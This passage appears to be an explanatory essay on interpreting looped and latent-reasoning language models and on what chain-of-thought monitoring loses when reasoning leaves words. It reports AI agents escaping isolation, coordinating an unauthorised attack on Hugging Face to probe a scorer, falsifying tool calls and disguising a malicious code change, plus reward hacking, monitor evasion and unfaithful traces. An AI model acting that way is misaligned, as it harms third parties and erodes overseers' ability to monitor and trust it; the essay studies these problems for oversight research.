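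The same experiments show another reason a patch can fail. In the second kind of model, the logit lens could still identify a certain entity 96.9% of the time several iterations after the model had computed it. But when Liang and colleagues transplanted the state to a later position, the probability of the correct next entity was only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a state transplanted soon after it was computed. Adding a single direction that distinguishes fresh states from old ones raised the probability from 0.038 to 0.698. A donor state from the wrong iteration can therefore contain the right value in a form that the model no longer acts on. An investigator whose patch has no effect should try donors from neighbouring iterations before deciding that the site doesn't matter.

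### Training an edit

Instead of taking the edit from a lens, an investigator can train one. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, froze a small looped model that follows links around a ring of nodes and inserted a linear map M before an extra loop:

hₜ₊₁ = F(M(hₜ))

The map M treats each position separately, so it can't look up a link itself and has to make F, the repeated block, do it. Wu and colleagues trained one map to make the model advance one node further and another to make it advance two. The first reached its target 99.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the model without a map. The second reached its target 98.2% of the time. The same weights can therefore carry out different steps depending on the state that enters them.

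The maps control the model less reliably when they are reused. Applying the one-node map before two consecutive loops gave the right node in 93.6% of cases. On a separate set of problems, accuracy fell to 56.3% by the third loop, and mixed sequences of the two maps were right only 10.1% of the time by the eighth.

Wu and colleagues also tested Ouro-2.6B after lightly fine-tuning it on descriptions of people handing a letter from one to the next, with questions of up to four transfers. On 256 questions with eight transfers, the model got none right. With a trained linear map before loops 2, 3 and 4, it got 251 right. They then ran the model without the map and copied in only the attention patterns of 16 heads in loop 4, which determine the positions these heads read from. The model got 248 right. With patterns taken from the wrong loop, it got none right.

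A late edit can therefore redirect Ouro almost completely if it changes where the model attends. The comparison with the concept swaps isn't quite fair, because without the map the model had no correct answer for the edit to override, and Wu and colleagues had trained the map to produce the right result. A trained edit is better evidence of what the frozen layers can do than of what they normally do.

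### Making a model report a planted concept

In the swaps, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model was already using. They also tried to plant concepts unrelated to the prompt.

In the first task, they replaced the concept that the model had computed and was about to name with a different one. Huginn put the new concept among its top five tokens in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. In the second, they added the direction of an unrelated concept to the state and asked the model what it was thinking of. Ouro named the planted concept in 31% of trials at the strongest setting. Huginn ranked none of 97 planted concepts among its top 100 tokens, and the highest rank any reached in Qwen was 173.

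For example, as the edit grew stronger, the concept "lightning" rose from rank 7,524 to rank 8 in Ouro's answer. It rose from 10,533 to 189 in Qwen's and from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn's, though the weakest edit produced nearly all of Huginn's improvement.

Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to the training loss at its loop ends. Such a loss can't be a general requirement, because Gurnee and colleagues' ordinary models could report planted concepts without it. The swaps also covered every token position, while the planted concepts covered only the user's instruction, so attention had to carry them to where the model answered. Huginn may be bad at moving a foreign concept between positions rather than at naming one. Planting the concept at the answer position as well would help separate these explanations.

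### Changing layers in every iteration

In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) swapped layers in the middle of several models that each apply 24 layers in total, then measured how accurately the models predicted the last word of a passage and tracked the values of variables.

Kapl and colleagues found that a model that repeats the same four layers six times lost considerably more accuracy than an ordinary model, whether they swapped single layers or blocks of two. Another looped model was about as robust as the ordinary one. It runs four layers once, repeats the next four layers four times, and finishes with four more that run once. They credit the separate first and last layers, but this model also has 12 distinct layers, while the less robust one has four. Their robustness tests leave out a third model they had trained, which repeats 12 layers twice, so it is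 hard to tell whether the benefit comes from separate first and last layers or from having more distinct layers.

If the separate layers do help, edits to Huginn's repeated block should be less disruptive than similar edits to Ouro, which has no separate layers. But Ouro's loop may be less sensitive to edits because it is much longer than Huginn's four-layer loop.

A small change to the state can make a looped model fail if it acts in every loop. Ouro rescales its state at the end of each loop. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed this step after every loop except the last. On true-or-false logic circuits, the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B after four loops fell from 64.2% to zero, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model stopped producing either of the two permitted answers. When they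 kept the rescaling after loops 2 and 4 only, accuracy was 49.6%. The state's length never exceeded about twice its value after one loop, so runaway growth does not seem to explain the failure.

They then trained small looped models with and without the rescaling, using 16 random seeds for each. The models without it did no worse. So the collapse shows that Ouro, as trained, depends on the rescaling, but not that looped models in general need it. Any ablation that acts in every loop calls for the same caution, because its effects can build up across loops.

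### One model per design

Wang and Reid compare one pretrained model of each design, Ouro and Huginn. The two models differ in architecture, training recipe and scale, as Wang and Reid acknowledge, and any of these differences could explain why Ouro rebuilds an edited concept or why Huginn loses one.

Two models with the same design can respond quite differently to the same kind of edit, depending on how they were trained. In five matched pairs of small models, Wu and colleagues kept the architecture, initial weights and inputs the same and varied only whether the loss applied to every loop or just the last. When the loss applied to every loop, a linear map could make the model advance one node 100% of the time and two nodes 13.2% of the time. When it applied only to the last loop, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%.

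*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) offers a way to separate the other differences. It changes Ouro's design into Huginn's in controlled steps, testing separately where the loop sits, whether the model receives the prompt again at each iteration, and how the model organises its state. It compares benchmark scores, and placing the loop between separate first and last layers gave the clearest gains. Repeating the concept swaps and input swaps on these models would show which of the changes determines whether an edit survives.

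## What is lost when reasoning is not written in words

The probes and patches in the experiments above all began with a guess about what the model was representing. Researchers looked for a 7 because Mia's problem calls for one, and they swapped France for Japan because the prompt asked about a capital city. A person reading a written trace doesn't have to guess first, but a researcher probing latent reasoning does, even when they know where every slot and iteration is. This explains much of the opposition to latent reasoning among safety researchers.

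### What a reader can do with a trace

Suppose the model answers 12 to Mia's problem because it remembers the answer from a leaked test. An investigator who patches an 8 into the third slot will see the answer stay at 12, and may suspect a second copy of the 7 or a route that bypasses the slot. The experiment gives no hint of the leaked test. A model that writes out its reasoning might mention the test, and anyone reading the trace would then notice, even if they were only checking the arithmetic.

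Reading a trace also requires no access to the model's weights and no labelled examples, so another language model can do it while the first is still working. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 on a model that was learning to solve programming tasks and had found ways to pass the tests without writing working code. A monitor model caught much more of this cheating (known as reward hacking) when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. The cheating was often obvious because the first model had written down what it planned to do.

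Later that year, Korbak and many colleagues from AI companies, universities and safety organisations made the general case for preserving this ability, which they called monitorability. They gave two reasons to expect a model's intentions to show up in its trace. On a hard enough task, the model has to write because the text serves as its working memory. On easier tasks, it could often manage without writing, but current models tend to think in writing anyway. They called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a coauthor, as Gizmodo points out.

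The first reason depends on the architecture. An ordinary transformer has to write out intermediate steps when a calculation needs more sequential steps than its layers allow, and slots and loops relax that limit. A model with slots or loops may still tend to write down its plans, but training can change that tendency more easily than it can change a limit on depth.

### The Hugging Face investigation

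An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from written reasoning. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked mainly from over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

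The agents' reasoning suggested that they attacked mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to their tasks. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their results. The table gives the reasons that METR's analysis found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

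| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The difference between 97 and 89 is small, and AI agents made these classifications without a detailed human check. When each agent was given one main motive in the same analysis, that motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

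These motives would have been hard to infer from actions alone, because an agent looking for the scorer's code would search many of the same private files as one looking for solutions. Probes and patches would have helped only if someone had already thought that an agent might be looking for the scorer's code. In this case, the investigators could discover that motive by reading the written reasoning.

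The reasoning also showed what the agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset for access, but dropped the idea after another reasoned that this would be social engineering and vetoed it. METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six real cases, and none of those agents alerted one.

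The action log would show that no agent raised the alarm, but only the reasoning can show that hardly any wrote about doing so. The transcripts can't show whether more of them considered it without writing it down.

In one respect, the written reasoning was a better record than the log of actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, all apparently as small tests, though METR could not rule out subtler cases. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning. In one example, an agent wrote in its reasoning beside a false entry that the test had worked. METR is unsure why the agents left their reasoning alone, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. If so, the quality of this record depended on a training decision that another developer might not make.

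### What would have survived without the traces

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, described the written reasoning as one of the only ways that investigators could piece together the incident. That is true of the agents' motives, but METR reconstructed who organised what by tracing the agents' messages to one another, which were also in words and recorded requests, assignments, results and vetoes. Agents that reasoned in latent state would still have had to write to one another, unless they exchanged vectors as well. Their messages would have preserved much of the coordination and the order of events, but their private reasons for joining and the doubts they kept to themselves would mostly have been lost.

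Patching requires a working model, so it could not have replaced the transcripts, which could still be read without one. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers.

Investigators could save latent states instead, and for small slot models this would take little storage. Six GPT-2 vectors of 768 numbers take up about 9 kilobytes at two bytes per number, compared with 60 bytes for a 30-token trace (my calculation, not a published figure). But the saved vectors would be of limited use without the model, because the logit lens requires its output layer and patching requires the whole network. A probe trained before the incident would still work, but it could detect only what it was trained to detect.

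The investigation also shows that traces are harder to read in bulk than they look. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. METR used about $400,000 of API credits, supplied by OpenAI, to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that METR did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.

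The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private code repository under a bland description. The first reading agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents had approved the change. METR could not rule out that the readers misled it deliberately, because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

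The reasoning was sometimes obscure to people too. METR's paraphrases mark phrases that the investigators could not understand, and some passages make sense only with a great deal of context. An investigator of latent state has a worse version of this problem, but the realistic comparison for six opaque vectors is thousands of pages of abbreviated notes, most of which no person will ever read, rather than a page of clear English.

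### What traces leave out

A clear written trace can also omit the real cause of an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, the models usually didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning and presented some other route to the same answer.

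Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one event came before another and whether it came after. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that they leaned towards an answer first and argued for it afterwards. Aswal and colleagues also cite *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 paper by Boppana and colleagues, as evidence that written steps may have little causal influence on the answer.

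These findings undermine some uses of a trace more than others. A bank that wants to know why a model rejected a loan needs the trace to include the actual cause. A monitor can still detect misconduct from an incomplete trace, as long as the misconduct appears somewhere in it. Following a hint also takes so little computation that the model doesn't need to write about it, while a plan with many dependent steps is harder to carry out without notes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had such plans and wrote about them at length.

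This defence of monitoring explains why incriminating text is good evidence of a problem, but a model can also misbehave without writing about it, so clean text isn't good evidence that there is no problem. Developers have to keep measuring how often this happens because the rate varies from one model to the next.

Investigators can test a written step with the same kind of intervention they use on a slot. If Mia's model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and someone changes the 7 to an 8, the answer should become 13. If it stays at 12, the written sum did not determine the answer. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping whole traces, and most of the answers changed.

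### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

The newest measurements suggest that reasoning traces are becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, is quoted in The Stack as saying that Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than Sol. A full-context monitor reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Because the result holds at most output lengths, shorter traces alone probably don't explain it.

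OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports how well models follow instructions about their written reasoning. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. Sol's success rate was 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking managed only 1.7%. OpenAI treats low scores as reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, the model sometimes succeeded.

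The same overview reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The lower count may reflect better behaviour, but a monitor that reads reasoning will also raise fewer flags if the written reasoning reveals less, so the count should be checked against evidence of what the models did.

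One of OpenAI's own measures shows this problem clearly. The system card reports how often Astra reasons about how OpenAI will grade, reward or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. On 9 September, OpenAI revised this section to stress that the measure counts only what the model writes in its chain of thought. A later model that writes less about grading will therefore score better, even if grading influences its behavior just as much.

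Outsiders can't tell whether looping explains the decline. Kahn reports that OpenAI used looped layers in part of Astra. OpenAI researchers who objected to the coverage said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which in effect confirms that some of the network loops. Pachocki wrote that monitoring may become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". This is plausible, since a more capable model of any design can do more between one written token and the next. Looping has the same effect, so separating the two causes would require a matched control, the same model trained without the loop.

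Kahn's article also describes a looped model as producing no words except its final answer. That isn't true of Ouro or Huginn, which can write out their steps, or of Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI monitors. Several of the experts he consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Such a standard would have to limit how much a model may compute without writing, and the present measurements are a rough basis for doing so.

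### Can a latent thought be unfaithful?

If traces can omit or misrepresent the cause of an answer, latent state might seem more faithful because it has no readable version to falsify. This is the first argument in *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*. A language model can easily change how its trace looks, for example by writing in capitals when a user asks. The author suspects that models have less control over their latent thoughts and over how a tool will interpret them.

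A slot's vector can't be false the way a written step can, because it is part of the model's computation and not a statement about it. But nobody can use the vector as an explanation until a lens, a probe or a decoder turns it into something readable, and that readable version is a statement about the computation, which can be wrong.

Aswal and colleagues warn of "false interpretability", where a latent state may contain information that looks like an explanation but has nothing to do with the model's behaviour. For example, a probe could read Liang and Pan's sixth slot, but the answer did not depend on it. Aswal and colleagues also cite work by Bhatia and colleagues in which the Jacobian lens suggested that a model was following a certain strategy, but interventions on those directions didn't support this.

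Aswal and colleagues warn that a misleading readout could lead auditors to monitor the wrong features and miss the computation that causes harm. An auditor reading a written trace at least knows that the model produced the words, whereas a false statement decoded from a vector might come from the model, the decoder or the data used to train the decoder. Faithfulness is therefore still a problem with latent reasoning, but part of the problem moves into the decoding tool, where people can and need to test for it.

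### Turning latent states into sentences

The logit lens gives a list of tokens, and someone still has to work out how they relate. A tool that could turn the vector at Mia's third slot into "3 and 4 make 7" might recover some of what latent reasoning loses. Forward chaining does something like this for arithmetic by proposing equations and testing them against edited questions. A more general approach is to train a language model to describe the vectors.

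The hard part is finding correct descriptions to train on. The *research notes* point out that making labelled examples would require having already solved the problem of interpreting these models. The notes therefore use tasks whose answers a program can produce. Given latent vectors from a CODI model, the decoder (or oracle) had to predict how much removing a step would affect the final answer, what the final answer would be, or what prompt the vectors came from.

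None of these tasks involves describing what a step does, so the oracle, unsurprisingly, mostly described the steps wrongly. People can spot such errors in school arithmetic by working out the steps themselves, but they can't do this for a problem whose intermediate steps nobody knows.

The notes suggest training the oracle on the written steps that Coconut's slots replace. This would supply plenty of labels, but Coconut's loss doesn't require a slot to hold the step it replaced. The oracle, like a linear probe, could also do the addition itself and report a 7 that the original model never computed. Because the oracle is a language model, it could do the same with much harder problems.

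An investigator could detect this by keeping Mia's question the same and patching in a vector from donors whose first sum is 8. An oracle that reads the slot should report 8, while one that works from traces of the question should report 7. If the oracle reports 8 and the model answers 13, the oracle's description also matches what the model used. This test needs both a decoder and a patch, and the notes contain no record of anyone trying it.

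Another idea in the notes is to reverse CODI's method by training a model to write a text that ends in the same hidden state as a given latent vector. One could then check the text by running it through the model and comparing the two states. The author had not yet tried this. Even a perfect match would show only that the text is equivalent for the model's later steps. Different texts can lead to the same state, so the slot may have reached it in a different way.

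Fluency is a poor sign of accuracy in all these methods, because a decoder can repair faulty vectors, as the one Ouali and colleagues built apparently did. Such repairs might be welcome in a tutoring program, but in an investigation they would hide the error someone was trying to find.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe are more hopeful. Prompted by calls to preserve written reasoning, they asked whether current latent models are a cause for concern, and concluded that those they studied mostly encode processes people can interpret. Their evidence supports this for school arithmetic. But their method verified a solution for only a minority of wrong answers, and investigators usually examine a model's reasoning after something has gone wrong.

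Arithmetic is also an easy case because everyone knows roughly what the steps should be. The notes describe a search for a latent reasoning model to study on natural-language tasks, where it makes sense to ask whether a model is scheming, but the search found none that performed well on a wide range of them. So success on school problems doesn't show whether a decoder could reveal a plan that nobody had thought to look for.

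### Mixing written and latent steps

A developer could also keep some of the reasoning in words. Coconut's training includes stages like this, in which slots replace the first steps and the model writes the rest. There, a model solving Mia's problem would work out the first sum in its slots and then write "7 + 5 = 12", so the text would show the 7 but not the addition that produced it.

This arrangement allows two checks. Patching an 8 into the slots should make the model write "8 + 5 = 13", which would show that the written step depends on the latent one. Changing the written 7 to an 8 should also lead to 13, which would show that the answer depends on the written step. If the first check fails, the model probably computed the 7 outside the slots, and if the second fails, the written step may have no effect on the answer. Neither check requires a probe, because the value appears in the model's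 next words.

The main design question is then which steps to write down. Coconut's curriculum hides the first steps, where a model would interpret the question and choose an approach. For an agent, those may be the most important steps to read. It could decide in its slots to attack another company's servers, then write out ordinary-looking technical steps. Monitoring would work better if the model hid routine calculation and wrote down its decisions, but developers would have to train it to tell the two apart. They could test this by patching the latent steps and checking whether a decision ever changes while the text stays the same.

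Looped models that write a trace, such as Ouro's "Thinking" versions and, if the reports are right, Astra, combine written and unwritten reasoning in a different way. They keep the trace and do additional computation for each token. It is useful to measure how hard a problem these models can solve without writing anything, because that limits how much reasoning can be missing from the trace.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in this way on mathematics problems and found it well ahead of earlier GPT models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate, and the institute was unable to complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it acts as an agent. A good score on mathematics without notes may not carry over to a long task in which the agent must track many events.

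Researchers could learn more about how looping affects monitorability by varying the number of iterations in an open looped model than by examining the architecture alone. If reasoning has moved from the text into the loop, running fewer iterations should either lower accuracy or, after retraining, make the model write more. If accuracy and the written reasoning hardly change, the loop isn't replacing much written reasoning.

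### Training states to stay readable

A third approach is to train for readability. Ouro's loop-end loss does this for the next word, and SIM-CoT, the extension of CODI, does it for the text of whole reasoning steps.

Besides affecting the readout, this kind of supervision made Coconut somewhat more responsive to Jin and colleagues' edited puzzles. But Aswal and colleagues warn that making a model depend more on its latent thoughts does not show that those thoughts are faithful reasoning. Training could teach a slot to display a 7 while the model still gets its answer from the prompt, and the readout would look perfect on every test problem. To check whether the model uses the 7, an investigator has to overwrite it and see whether the answer changes, as with an unsupervised slot.

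Wrong answers are also a good test of a readout. In the problem about Bailey's allowance, a useful readout would show Coconut's mistaken addition. A slot trained to match the textbook solution might show subtraction instead, because training rewarded subtraction at that position. Such supervision can also cover only problems with human-written solutions, so it pulls the readout towards the expected method and makes it less useful for detecting unexpected ones, which monitoring requires.

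It may be possible to monitor latent state without turning it into words. Aswal and colleagues propose monitoring the directions to which the answer is most sensitive. On ProsQA, the vectors of most of their models hardly changed from slot to slot, so copying the previous vector predicted the next one about as well as anything they fitted. The vectors changed more within the sensitive directions. A monitor of the whole vector could therefore miss most of the activity that affects the answer.

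A monitor of this kind could alert a person to an unusual state, but it couldn't show what was unusual about it. It would be most useful alongside a trace. OpenAI also concludes from Astra's results that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought, though it still treats monitorable reasoning as a core research aim.

### Matching access to the task

Traces are best for finding something to investigate, which is then best tested with a patch. METR's readers could find an unexpected interest in the scorer in the traces, but they couldn't remove that interest from an agent to see whether it would still have joined the attack. Someone with a working slot model could run the equivalent experiment on a number, with only six positions to search, but would have to know which number to change. The table shows which kind of access suits each task and what to check before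 relying on the result.

| Task | Most useful access | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Discover a plan that nobody expected | Written trace | Don't treat a clean trace as proof that there was no plan |
| Monitor many runs as they happen | Trace and actions, read by another model | Have people review a sample |
| Reconstruct an incident after the model is gone | Saved traces, messages and actions | Compare the records for false entries |
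| Find a cause that the trace omits | Controlled changes to the prompt | Confirm that the answer changes and the trace doesn't mention why |
| Test whether a known value affects the answer | Patch at a slot or edit to a written token | Compare with a donor that has the same value |
| Change one value and leave the rest alone | Patch at a slot, or a concept edit held over several loops | See whether later steps use the new value |
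| Describe a latent state in words | Trained decoder, with a patch | Insert a value that conflicts with the prompt and see whether the description and the answer both follow it |
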